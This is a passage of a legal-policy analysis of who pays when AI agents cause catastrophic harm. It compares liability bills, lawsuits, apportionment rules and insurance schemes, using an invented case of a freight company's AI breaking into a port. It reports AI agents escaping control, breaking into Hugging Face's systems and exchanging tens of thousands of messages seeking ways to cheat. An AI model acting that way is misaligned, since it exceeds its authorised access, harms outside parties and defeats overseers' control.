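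The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) takes a different approach and limits strict liability to very large losses. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in July as a model bill for legislatures to adopt. Any one of the following would count as catastrophic harm, whether from a single event or over 12 months:

- at least 100 deaths
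- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The bill covers general-purpose models that are powerful enough to cause such harm and that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Only the companies that train or control those models could be sued under it. If several of them contributed to the finished model, they would be jointly and severally liable, and would divide the damages among themselves according to how much each had helped cause the harm. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run the model) would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years afterwards.

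If the AI in the invented case ran on a covered model, the port would only need to prove that the developer's model caused the damage. The port's $2 billion loss is over the threshold, and the developer has $50 billion, so the port could collect the full amount.

The bill would do much less to deter the owner. It exempts deployers, end users and hosting firms, and voids any contract that makes them reimburse the developer. The port could still sue the owner for negligence under existing law, but would have little reason to once the developer had paid. An owner who had set no limits on the AI might therefore pay nothing, unless the developer could recover part of the payment from the owner under some other rule. A drafter who wants both owners and developers to be careful should combine this bill with a rule that makes controllers liable.

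A fixed threshold also gives the parties a reason to argue about the size of the loss. If the break-in had caused $990 million of property damage without seriously disrupting the port, the port would have to prove negligence. The developer would therefore have good reason to spend heavily on valuation experts to argue that the damage fell below the threshold.

Bills in Rhode Island and New York take another approach, which Weil supports. They cover conduct by an AI that would be a tort if a human had done it. If neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended the conduct or was careless about it, the developer would be liable however careful it had been. This would help victims when nobody is at fault, but in the port's case the freight company was careless, so the developer could argue that the rule does not apply. If that argument succeeded, the port could recover only from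 the freight company, which has $20 million. A better version would also make the developer liable when a careless user cannot pay.

### The California lawsuits

On 29 September 2026 a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in, claiming that OpenAI broke California's law against unauthorised computer access. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

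The claim about the agents requires a court to accept that software can know something in the legal sense, and then to attribute that knowledge to OpenAI, so it has the same problem as vicarious liability. The claim about the humans avoids this problem but needs stronger evidence than negligence does. Wilful blindness generally means that someone suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. Turning off a safeguard might be careless without meeting that standard, so the claim could depend largely on whether OpenAI's staff knew of earlier escapes.

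LASST did not own the computers, so it cannot sue directly under the anti-hacking law. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI may reply that explaining AI incidents is LASST's normal work.

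LASST wants an order to stop OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access and from using unfair business practices. The Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages, so even a complete victory would not determine how much OpenAI owed a victim. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". News reports up to December 2026 mention no ruling.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit against OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told his office about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, not all of which were attacks on outsiders. Bonta wants court orders, repayment of profits, and a penalty of $2,500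 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court had ruled on his claims at the time of the report.

Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, also in San Francisco, to stop them from developing more advanced models. The non-profits allege in their complaint that the defendants know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

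If a court accepted that, it would help future claimants prove that an escape was foreseeable, but it would not settle whether any particular precaution was worth its cost. These cases may also fail for reasons unrelated to fault. MLex (2026) noted in August that some observers thought consumer protection law was a poor fit for accidents in internal tests of models that were not being sold.

### What AB 316 leaves to be proved

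California's Assembly Bill 316, signed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new ground for suing, so a claimant in negligence must still prove every element of the tort. The defendant can still offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or entities.

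The foreseeability exception may allow defendants to make much of the forbidden excuse anyway. OpenAI could not tell a Californian jury that it owes nothing because its agents acted on their own, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to escape through an unknown flaw and attack Hugging Face. Both arguments rely on largely the same facts, so judges will have to decide how to distinguish them.

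The reference to other entities matters more for an AI-run company. The developer in the invented case cannot blame the AI, but it can blame the freight company, which is a legal entity. The owner can do the same, and could also argue that AB 316 doesn't cover it because it only held shares in a company that used the AI. A legislature could close these gaps by extending the ban to anyone who controls such a company, and by stopping defendants from reducing their liability by blaming a company they own.

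### When several agents and firms contributed

All three grounds require the port to prove causation, so it must first find out whose AI was involved. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but could not identify the model. It learned which model it was only when OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. If OpenAI had kept quiet, a strict liability claim might have failed as completely as a negligence claim.

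Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. This test works badly for a single agent in a group of 700, because the other 699 would probably have caused the harm without it. This is a serious problem when the agents belong to different firms, because each firm can argue that the other firms' agents would have caused the harm anyway. When one company runs them all, the claimant can ask instead what would have happened if the company had kept the whole group contained.

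Suppose the freight company's AI had hired two outside agents, run by separate firms, one to find passwords and the other to write the attack software. If the port shows that the attack needed both agents, each firm's conduct can count as a cause. If either agent's work would have been enough on its own, American courts may still treat both as causes, as they do when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

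Sometimes the port will know only that one of the two firms did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. He could not prove who had fired it. California's Supreme Court made each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the pellet wasn't his. The rule suits AI agents quite well, because firms can keep logs that show what their agents did. But the rule applied because both hunters had been careless, so the port would first have to prove that both firms were careless, unless a statute made them strictly liable.

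The law of concerted action goes further, since it can make a defendant liable for harm that someone else directly caused. It applies to people who carry out a wrongful plan together, and to those who knowingly give someone substantial help in committing a wrong. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two young drivers were racing on a public road in Delaware when one of them crashed into another car. The court held both liable, although the other racer had not hit anyone.

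The defendant need not know every detail of the wrong. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a burglar killed a doctor during a break-in. The burglar's partner had kept the accounts and handled the sale of stolen goods for years. She did not take part in the burglary or plan any killing, but a federal appeals court held her liable because she had knowingly helped a criminal business in which violence was foreseeable.

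On this basis, the port could sue a firm that knew the freight company's AI was attacking computers and kept supplying it with tools. It would find it harder to sue a firm that sold the same service to everybody. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of a terrorist attack sued social media companies for hosting the terrorist group's material. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had provided an ordinary service and had not consciously taken part in the attack. The hosting firm in the invented case would rely on this decision. Its defence would be weaker if the port had warned the firm during the attack and the firm had left the servers running.

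AI agents can behave as though they are acting in concert, but the doctrine of concerted action is hard to apply to the firms that run them. The Hugging Face agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to cheat, and humans who did this would plainly have had a common plan. But if agents from three firms make such a plan and no human knows about it, the firms have not agreed to anything. A court would have to attribute the agents' knowledge to the firms, and it would have little basis in existing law for doing so.

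A statute could provide that basis by treating an agreement between AI agents as an agreement between the principals who control them. Once the port proved that a principal's agent had joined the plan, that principal would be liable for the whole loss. The port would not have to work out which agent shut down which crane. This rule could be harsh on a firm whose agent unknowingly answered one harmless question, so the statute should require that the agent gave substantial help and had information showing that the plan was unlawful.

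### If the AI-run company did not exist

In the invented case, the court placed 60% of the fault on the freight company. Suppose instead that there was no company and the owner had run the AI as a personal business. The $20 million of business assets would belong to the owner, who would have $620 million in all. The court could not leave the 60% with the AI, so it would have to assign that share to another party.

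The table shows what the port could collect under several liability. The hosting firm pays its full $80 million in every row.

| What happens to the 60% | Owner pays | Developer pays | Port collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company exists and keeps it | $300 million, plus $20 million from the company | $300 million | $700 million (35%) |
| The owner inherits it | $620 million | $300 million | $1 billion (50%) |
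| The court spreads it in proportion to the other shares | $620 million | $750 million | $1.45 billion (72.5%) |
| The developer inherits it | $300 million | $1.5 billion | $1.88 billion (94%) |
| Nobody inherits it | $300 million | $300 million | $680 million (34%) |

Most of the freight company's share of the fault would naturally fall to the owner. The court blamed the company for the way it used the AI, and without the company the owner would be using the AI. The owner would then also be the deployer, with a 75% share of the fault.

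The developer should bear part of the 60% share if the break-in came from a tendency that the model acquired in training and that the owner could not have discovered. Spreading the 60% in proportion to the other shares is simple, but it would raise the hosting firm's share from 10% to 25% even though the firm had done nothing more. Leaving the 60% with nobody would amount to accepting the excuse that the AI was to blame, which AB 316 forbids in California.

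The first two rows involve the same people, AI and damage, but registering a company reduces the owner's bill from $620 million to $320 million, which includes the $20 million it loses in the company. A drafter can remove most of this advantage by providing that an AI's conduct counts as the conduct of whoever had the power to set its aims and limits, even if a company stands between them. The port would still have to prove negligence or rely on strict liability, but the owner could no longer argue that the careless party was a company with no humans in it.

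## Dividing the debt among several defendants

In the invented case, the freight company bears 60% of the fault, its owner and the developer 15% each, and the hosting firm 10%. The freight company, its owner and the hosting firm are together $1.3 billion short of what they owe. Unless the whole industry pays into a common fund, the rule for dividing the debt determines how much of that shortfall the developer pays and how much the port loses.

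### What the port collects under each rule

The figures are in millions of dollars and show what each defendant finally pays.

| Rule | Freight company | Owner | Developer | Hosting firm | Port collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 20 | 300 | 300 | 80 | 700 (35%) |
| Joint and several liability only for defendants with at least 50% of the fault | 20 | 300 | 300 | 80 | 700 (35%) |
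| Owner jointly and severally liable for the company's share only | 20 | 600 | 300 | 80 | 1,000 (50%) |
| Each defendant with under half the fault owes up to twice its own share | 20 | 600 | 600 | 80 | 1,300 (65%) |
| Joint and several liability for all four | 20 | 600 | 1,300 | 80 | 2,000 (100%) |

The hybrid rule in the second row resembles a common American compromise. Most states have cut back joint and several liability since the 1980s, and some keep it only for defendants whose share of the fault reaches a threshold. Iowa sets the threshold at 50% and Pennsylvania at 60%, with exceptions in both states. The compromise spares defendants who played a small part from owing the whole loss, but it helps the victim only if the defendant most at fault has money. Here only the freight company is over the threshold, and it has $20 million, so the port collects no more than it would under several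 liability. If the statute counted the company's fault as the owner's, the owner would have 75% of the fault and would owe the whole loss, and the port would collect $1 billion.

Lowering the threshold creates a different problem, because a small change in a defendant's share of the fault can greatly change what it pays. With a threshold of 15%, the rule would cover the developer, which would pay $1.3 billion. If the jury had put 14% of the fault on the developer instead, it would have paid $280 million. South Dakota avoids this jump by capping the liability of a defendant with less than half the fault at twice its own share. That rule (fourth row) leaves the port $700 million short.

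Any rule based on percentages also gives the developer a reason to blame others. Under several liability, each percentage point its lawyers shift onto the freight company saves the developer $20 million and costs the port the same amount, because the freight company has no money left. The developer could even blame someone who is not in court, such as an unidentified firm whose agents joined the attack. ALEC's *Fair Share Act*, a model bill from a group of mainly conservative American state legislators and businesses, lets the victim ask the judge to remove such an absentee from the list. The judge must do so unless the defendant has enough evidence against the absentee to justify a trial on the point. A drafter who chooses several liability should include at least this protection.

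### Contribution and unpaid shares

Joint and several liability determines what the victim can collect, but not how the defendants share the cost among themselves. For a long time, the common law did not let a defendant who had paid recover a share from the others. In *Merryweather v Nixan* (1799), a man who had paid the full £840 for damage to a mill sued the other wrongdoer for half, and the English court rejected his claim. England and nearly all American states now allow such claims, known as claims for contribution.

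Suppose the port collects all $2 billion from the developer, whose own share is $300 million. The developer can recover only $20 million from the freight company and $80 million from the hosting firm, because that is all they have. The amount it can recover from the owner depends on how the statute treats uncollectible shares.

If the owner has to contribute only its own share, it pays $300 million and keeps $300 million, even though its company did most of the wrong. The developer bears $1.6 billion. If the court instead reallocates the unpaid shares among the defendants who still have money, the owner and the developer have to cover another $1.3 billion between them, of which the company left $1.18 billion unpaid and the hosting firm $120 million. The owner and the developer are equally at fault, so each takes on $650 million of this. The owner then owes $950 million but has only $600 million,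 so it pays that and the developer bears $1.3 billion, as in the table. A drafter who wants this result has to write reallocation into the contribution rule.

The victim may also have to bear part of an unpaid share. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute of 1977, spreads that share over all the other parties in proportion to their fault, including a claimant who was partly to blame. Suppose the port had ignored a warning about a flaw in its software, and the court moved 5% of the fault from the freight company to the port. Once the other three defendants had paid their $700 million, the developer and the port would divide the remaining $1.3 billion 15 to 5, so the developer would pay $975 million and the port would bear $325 million. Under ordinary joint and several liability, the port would bear only its own $100 million.

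The Minnesota case *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud* shows how a clause reallocating uncollectible shares can conflict with a fault threshold for joint and several liability. A woman was hurt when her husband pushed her wheelchair over an unmarked drop at a church school. She did not sue him, and the jury assigned half the fault to him and half to the diocese. Under Minnesota law, a defendant was jointly and severally liable only if it had more than 50% of the fault, but another clause required courts to reallocate uncollectible shares. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court held that this clause did not apply to a defendant below the threshold, so the diocese owed only its half. An AI statute that includes both rules should specify which one prevails.

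### When the harm can be divided

Under joint and several liability, a defendant owes damages for all the harm it helped to cause, but not for other harm. If it can show a reasonable basis for separating its part of the damage from the rest, it owes only that part. The separation depends on what the defendant caused rather than how much it was to blame. The freight company's AI could not have broken in without the developer's model, so the developer may have caused all the damage even though it bears only 15% of the fault.

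The leading American case, *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), arose under the same clean-up statute as *Bestfoods*. A farm-chemicals business had polluted a site in Arvin, California, and gone bust. Two railway companies owned part of the land. The trial judge worked out their share from three facts: they owned 19% of the site, they had leased it to the business for 45% of the time it operated, and only two of the three main chemicals had spilled on their part. The judge multiplied these figures to get about 6%, then added half as much again as a margin for error, making 9%. The Supreme Court accepted the estimate, which left the government to bear most of the clean-up cost because the polluting business could not pay.

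The arithmetic is rough because it assumes, for example, that pollution was proportional to area. Defendants in AI cases will have far more numbers to offer, since logs can record every action an agent takes, but the number of actions is a poor measure of damage. One agent might send 10,000 harmless queries while another wrecks the cranes with a single command.

Timing could be a better basis for dividing the debt. Suppose the port had telephoned the developer during the attack, $500 million of the damage came after the call, and the developer's only careless act was to ignore it. The developer could then argue that it owed no more than $500 million, which would limit the port to recovering $1.2 billion in total. That seems fair, because the developer's carelessness did not cause the earlier damage. A statute could allow this argument by treating a coordinated break-in as one harm unless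 a defendant proves which part of the damage its conduct did not cause.

### The effect on settlement

Most cases settle, so a drafter also needs to know how the rule affects bargaining. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz found in *Multidefendant Settlements* (1994) that joint and several liability can encourage or discourage settlement, depending on whether the victim's claims against the defendants are likely to succeed or fail together.

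Take a loss of $100 million and two rich defendants who are equally to blame. The victim has a 50% chance of beating each of them. If the two claims are independent, the victim has a 75% chance of beating at least one and collecting everything, so a trial is worth $75 million. If it settles with one defendant for an amount *x*, it can still sue the other for the rest, and its expected total is

*x* + ½(100 − *x*) = 50 + ½*x*.

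To match the $75 million it expects from a trial, the victim needs a settlement *x* of at least $50 million from the first defendant. But that defendant expects to lose only $37.5 million at trial, so the two will not settle unless doing so saves a lot in legal costs. If the victim would either win both claims or lose both, a trial is worth only $50 million to it. Any settlement then leaves the victim better off, and the first defendant would pay up to $25 million.

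Under strict liability, the port's claims would be closer to this second situation, because they would all depend on whether the AI caused the damage. In negligence, each defendant can argue separately that it was careful.

The drafter must also choose how a settlement reduces the claim against the other defendants. One method subtracts the amount paid. The port still recovers its full loss, but the owner has an incentive to settle cheaply at the developer's expense. If the owner settled for $50 million, the developer would pay $1.85 billion. To prevent this, California lets a judge reject a settlement that is far out of line with the settling party's likely share, taking that party's wealth into account.

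The other method subtracts the settling defendant's share of the fault, regardless of how much it paid. The US Supreme Court chose this method for maritime cases in *McDermott v. AmClyde* (1994), after a crane accident that caused $2.1 million of damage. The victim had settled with some defendants for $1 million, which was more than their share of the loss, but another defendant still had to pay its full 38% share, or $798,000.

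This second method would be risky for the port if the statute also counted the company's fault as the owner's. Suppose the owner offered $500 million, nearly everything it has. Accepting would cancel 75% of the port's claim, or $1.5 billion, and leave the port with $1 billion in total. Under the dollar method, the port could accept the same offer and still collect the full $2 billion. A rule that makes owners answer for their companies should therefore subtract only the dollars paid in a settlement and let a judge review the settlement.

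### Who should bear the unpaid share

The main argument for joint and several liability is that someone has to bear the risk that a defendant cannot pay, and the victim has the least reason to bear it. The port did nothing wrong and had no dealings with the freight company. The developer was careless, and it could have asked the owner for a guarantee or proof of insurance before licensing its model. The percentages do not weaken this argument, because they compare the wrongdoers only with one another, not with the port.

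Opponents reply that the rule makes the richest defendant pay. They often cite *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987). Aloysia Wood was driving a small car on a Disney ride when her fiancé rammed it from behind. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney. She had married him by the time of the trial, and Disney had to pay his share as well as its own, or 86% of her damages. Florida's Supreme Court upheld the award and left any change to the legislature, which abolished the rule in most cases in 2006.

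The objection is strongest when the rich defendant had little to do with the accident and no way to choose its fellow defendants. Disney could not realistically vet its visitors' fiancés, and a hosting firm with millions of customers is in much the same position. The objection is weak when the rich defendant is the owner, because joint liability would make it pay the share of a company it created, whose funding it chose and whose profits it took.

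The developer falls between the two. It can refuse to license a model for unsupervised work by a company with $20 million, but it can't easily watch what every licensee does afterwards. South Dakota's limit fits this position fairly well, because the developer pays something for its choice of customer without having to insure all of that customer's conduct. But the limit leaves the remaining $700 million of the port's loss unpaid, so a legislature that adopts it needs another source of money for catastrophic losses.

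### Whether the rule makes anyone more careful

In *Apportioning Damages among Potentially Insolvent Actors* (1990), Kornhauser and Revesz found that when some defendants may be unable to pay, neither joint and several liability nor several liability always creates better incentives. Which is better depends on how much each defendant owns.

Suppose the owner in the invented case could have put limits on the AI that cut the damage by a quarter, to $1.5 billion, with the same division of fault. Under several liability, the owner's bill would fall from $300 million to $225 million. Under joint and several liability, it would stay at $600 million, because the unpaid shares would still exceed everything the owner has. Joint and several liability therefore doubles what the owner would lose in a break-in, but leaves it with no financial reason to make the break-in less severe. The developer's bill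 would fall from $1.3 billion to $800 million, so the developer would receive the whole $500 million saving from limits that only the owner can set.

Joint and several liability could still produce those limits if the developer made them a condition of the licence. A developer could plausibly do this with a few large customers running whole companies, because it can negotiate and check their contracts. This is much less plausible for a model that anyone can rent by the hour.

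The best-known evidence comes from *First Do No Harm?* (2008), in which Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied millions of American births between 1989 and 2001, comparing states that changed their tort rules with states that did not. Where a state limited joint and several liability, doctors performed fewer procedures such as caesareans, and mothers had fewer complications in labour. Caps on damages for pain and suffering had the opposite effect. Currie and MacLeod favour the explanation that wealthy hospitals had been shielding doctors from part of the cost of their mistakes, and that doctors took more care once the reform made them bear more of it.

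In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (2012), the same two economists and Daniel Carvell later found that accidental deaths also fell after states limited the rule. One reason may be that rich defendants who owe only their own share work harder to bring the other wrongdoers into court.

This is evidence against assuming that wider liability means more safety. It applies best to the owner and the developer, who can both pay large sums. If the port could collect from the developer and the developer never sued the owner, the owner might become careless, as the doctors did. With $600 million at stake, the developer would almost certainly sue, but for smaller owners the lawsuit might cost more than it recovered. The findings apply much less to the freight company. A doctor with a career and insurance premiums to protect will respond to a larger share of the bill, but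 a company with $20 million has the same amount to lose whether it owes $1.2 billion or $2 billion.

### What current laws and bills provide

The three main instruments apply mainly to those who make, supply or use the AI, and none of them makes anyone pay simply for owning an AI-run company.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, is the only one of the three that is law. It imposes strict liability for defective products, expressly including software. Where two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable, and national law governs contribution between them. A business cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also helped cause the damage. As an exception to the contribution rules, a manufacturer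 that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to claim against that firm if the software proves defective, but this does not affect the victim.

The port would get nothing under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes is not covered. A family whose furniture was ruined in a container could sue, and could collect the full value from the developer if the AI was defective. The freight company's owner would be liable only if it had a role listed in the directive, such as manufacturer or importer, and holding shares is not a listed role.

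The directive forbids member states to adopt stricter or looser rules within its scope or to cap the liability it creates. But it allows national claims based on something other than a defect, so a member state could still make owners pay because they control an AI-run company. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so each country still sets its own rules for claims based on carelessness.

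Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. After a correction in May 2026, the new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so for some years which directive applies to an AI system may depend on its release date.

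The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI. Its rule for shared fault is hard to interpret. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", but liability for one's own portion is normally several only. If "portion" means share of fault, the developer in the invented case would owe $300 million. If it means the damage that would not have happened without the developer's conduct, the developer might owe all $2 billion. This ambiguity makes the sentence a poor model for other drafters.

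The clause might never apply to the port's case, because the bill makes a deployer liable only if it substantially modified the AI or intentionally misused it. A freight company that used a freight-managing AI as the developer intended did neither. The court would have to dismiss the company from the case on request, since the developer is solvent and can be sued. If the developer were insolvent or out of reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place and then seek reimbursement, but that rule doesn't address the port's problem, which is that the deployer has too little money.

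The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns" the AI product, but this does not cover the freight company's owner, who holds shares in a company that licenses the AI. The port could still sue the owner for negligence under state law, most of which the bill would leave in place. The port might have no claim of its own under the bill, which gives the right to sue to individuals and attorneys general without mentioning companies. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), an entry in a legislative tracker, still showed the bill in committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

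Senator Marsha Blackburn's nearly 300-page draft of March 2026 lists the same grounds for suing developers as the AI LEAD Act, and the same two for suing deployers, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (Stone, 2026) describes joint and several liability where both developer and deployer contributed to the harm. On that description, a freight company that had misused its AI and the developer would each be liable for the whole loss, so the port could collect in full from either. The owner would again contribute nothing unless the port or the developer had some other claim against it. The text was still a discussion draft in late April, when the senator publicised new supporters in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026).

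Other proposals have followed the Hugging Face break-in. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A federal law that overrides state rules needs its own provisions on dividing the debt. If it creates a duty of care but does not specify who pays an insolvent company's share, defendants will argue over whether state law still determines this, and the port may have to wait for an appeal court to decide.

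## Making sure there is money to collect

No defendant can pay more than it has, however a statute divides the debt. Several liability leaves the port in the hypothetical case $1.3 billion short, and joint and several liability closes that gap only because one of the four defendants owns $50 billion. To protect victims in cases without a rich developer, a drafter has to make sure money is set aside before a disaster or decide who must supply it afterwards.

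### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone who owns $30,000 has no more to fear from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they own.

Suppose that spending *x* on care leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises

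*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

Under strict liability, a party with assets *y* instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*),

where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of the two. If *y* is less than *h*, the party gains too little from being careful, so it takes too little care.

The precaution discussed earlier, making the freight company's AI ask a human before it enters another firm's network, costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the break-in from 1% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, it would save the company only $160,000 a year on average (0.8% of its $20 million), so the company would not pay for it unless it owned at least $250 million. Under negligence the threshold is $200 million, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the accident happens. Shavell showed that the threshold is generally lower under negligence, which makes the problem somewhat less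 severe. The freight company is an extreme example because its $20 million is far below either threshold.

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to insure. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, judgment-proof people who are indifferent to risk never buy insurance, and cautious ones buy it only if they have enough assets. An AI told to maximise the company's profit would probably not buy insurance either.

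The possible remedies differ in who pays and when. Owners supply minimum capital before the business opens. With insurance, the company pays a premium every year and the insurer pays after an accident. Other firms pay an industry levy only after a disaster. Punitive damages make a developer pay after a small accident, in the hope of preventing a large one.

### Capital and insurance

The table shows what the port would collect if the law required the freight company to hold more capital or buy insurance. The right-hand column applies if the owner must also pay the company's share of the debt.

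| Requirement | Several liability | Owner also answers for the company's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $700 million (35%) | $1,000 million (50%) |
| $500 million of capital, supplied by the owner | $1,000 million (50%) | $1,000 million (50%) |
| $500 million of insurance | $1,200 million (60%) | $1,500 million (75%) |

To meet the capital requirement, the owner would have to move $480 million into the company, leaving the owner with $120 million. This transfer gives the port more money to collect when limited liability protects the owner, but not when the owner must pay the company's debts anyway. Insurance adds money from outside the group. Under joint and several liability, the port would collect its full $2 billion with or without insurance, but $500 million of cover would reduce the developer's bill from $1.3 billion to $800 million.

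Capital requirements can also exclude businesses that ought to exist. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but on average causes only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would shut out people who could easily pay the average cost. A company can also lose its capital, for instance if the AI sends spare cash to the owner every night, so the statute would have to ban payments that take the company below the minimum.

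Insurance costs less to hold. If the yearly chance of a break-in is 1%, an insurer has to charge at least $5 million a year for $500 million of cover. The human check lowers the chance to 0.2%, so the premium could fall to $1 million. The company would save $4 million on its premium by spending $2 million on the check.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company is using the check. If it can't, the premium will be the same either way, and the company will have even less reason to pay for the check than before, because it has only $15 million left to lose after spending $5 million on the premium. The check then saves it $120,000. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) concluded that the best insurance requirement beats the best capital requirement when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Capital requirements may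 work better when insurers can't observe this.

An insurer could check some of an AI-run company's precautions fairly easily, by reading the logs, seeing which passwords the AI holds, and testing whether human oversight works. Judging whether the developer's training left the model with a dangerous tendency would be much harder, since developers can't reliably tell either. Compulsory insurance is therefore likely to improve how companies use AI more than how developers train it. A statute should give the insurer access to the company's logs and let it cancel the cover if the company refuses, provided it notifies a regulator first.

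The statute also has to specify what the policy must cover. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the customer intended, and the freight company's AI broke into the port on purpose. An insurer could refuse to pay by arguing that the AI's intention was the company's.

### What insurers sell and exclude

Drafters cannot assume insurers will sell the required cover. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for AI model errors that covers up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That much cover on the freight company would raise the port's recovery under several liability from $700 million to $750 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, told the paper that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some industry officials want the US government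 to backstop the risk.

Ordinary business policies have covered some AI losses without mentioning AI. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, insurers are now reducing this "silent AI" cover. Three standard exclusions for generative AI took effect in the United States in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for advertising and personal injury claims, which include defamation. Form CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage from products and completed work. Similar wording will probably spread to other kinds of policy, such as directors' insurance, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*.

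If the freight company's general policy included CG 40 47, its insurer could refuse to pay for the port's property damage. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the exclusion's definition of "generative AI" as broad enough to include automated decision-making tools, though the company might argue that an AI that runs a freight business falls outside it. The insurer WR Berkley has proposed a wider exclusion, for claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

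Insurers don't have to use these forms. AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so. The law firm Jones Day points out in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) that many existing policies still cover AI losses, though a customer may lose that cover at the next renewal.

Insurers worry more about many claims at once than about one large claim. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error. Insurance normally works because most customers don't have accidents in the same year. If thousands of companies use the same model, a single flaw could affect all of them.

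A law that required $500 million of cover today might therefore amount to a ban on AI-run companies. Weil would accept something similar for developers. He suggests requiring them to insure both before training a model and before releasing it, with more cover for more dangerous abilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy would have to stop. That would be reasonable if insurers had judged the model too dangerous, but they might refuse simply because they had no data. A legislature could start with a lower requirement and raise it as the insurance market grows, provided someone else covers larger losses in the meantime.

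### How the United States pays for nuclear accidents

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes a four-step scheme for large commercial reactors.

1. The operator must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million for each site. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.
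2. If the damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this raises up to $15 billion.
3. If that is still not enough, each owner can owe a surcharge of up to 5%. This brings the total, including the first layer, to about $16.3 billion.
4. The industry owes nothing above that cap. Congress then decides whether to provide more and where the money should come from.

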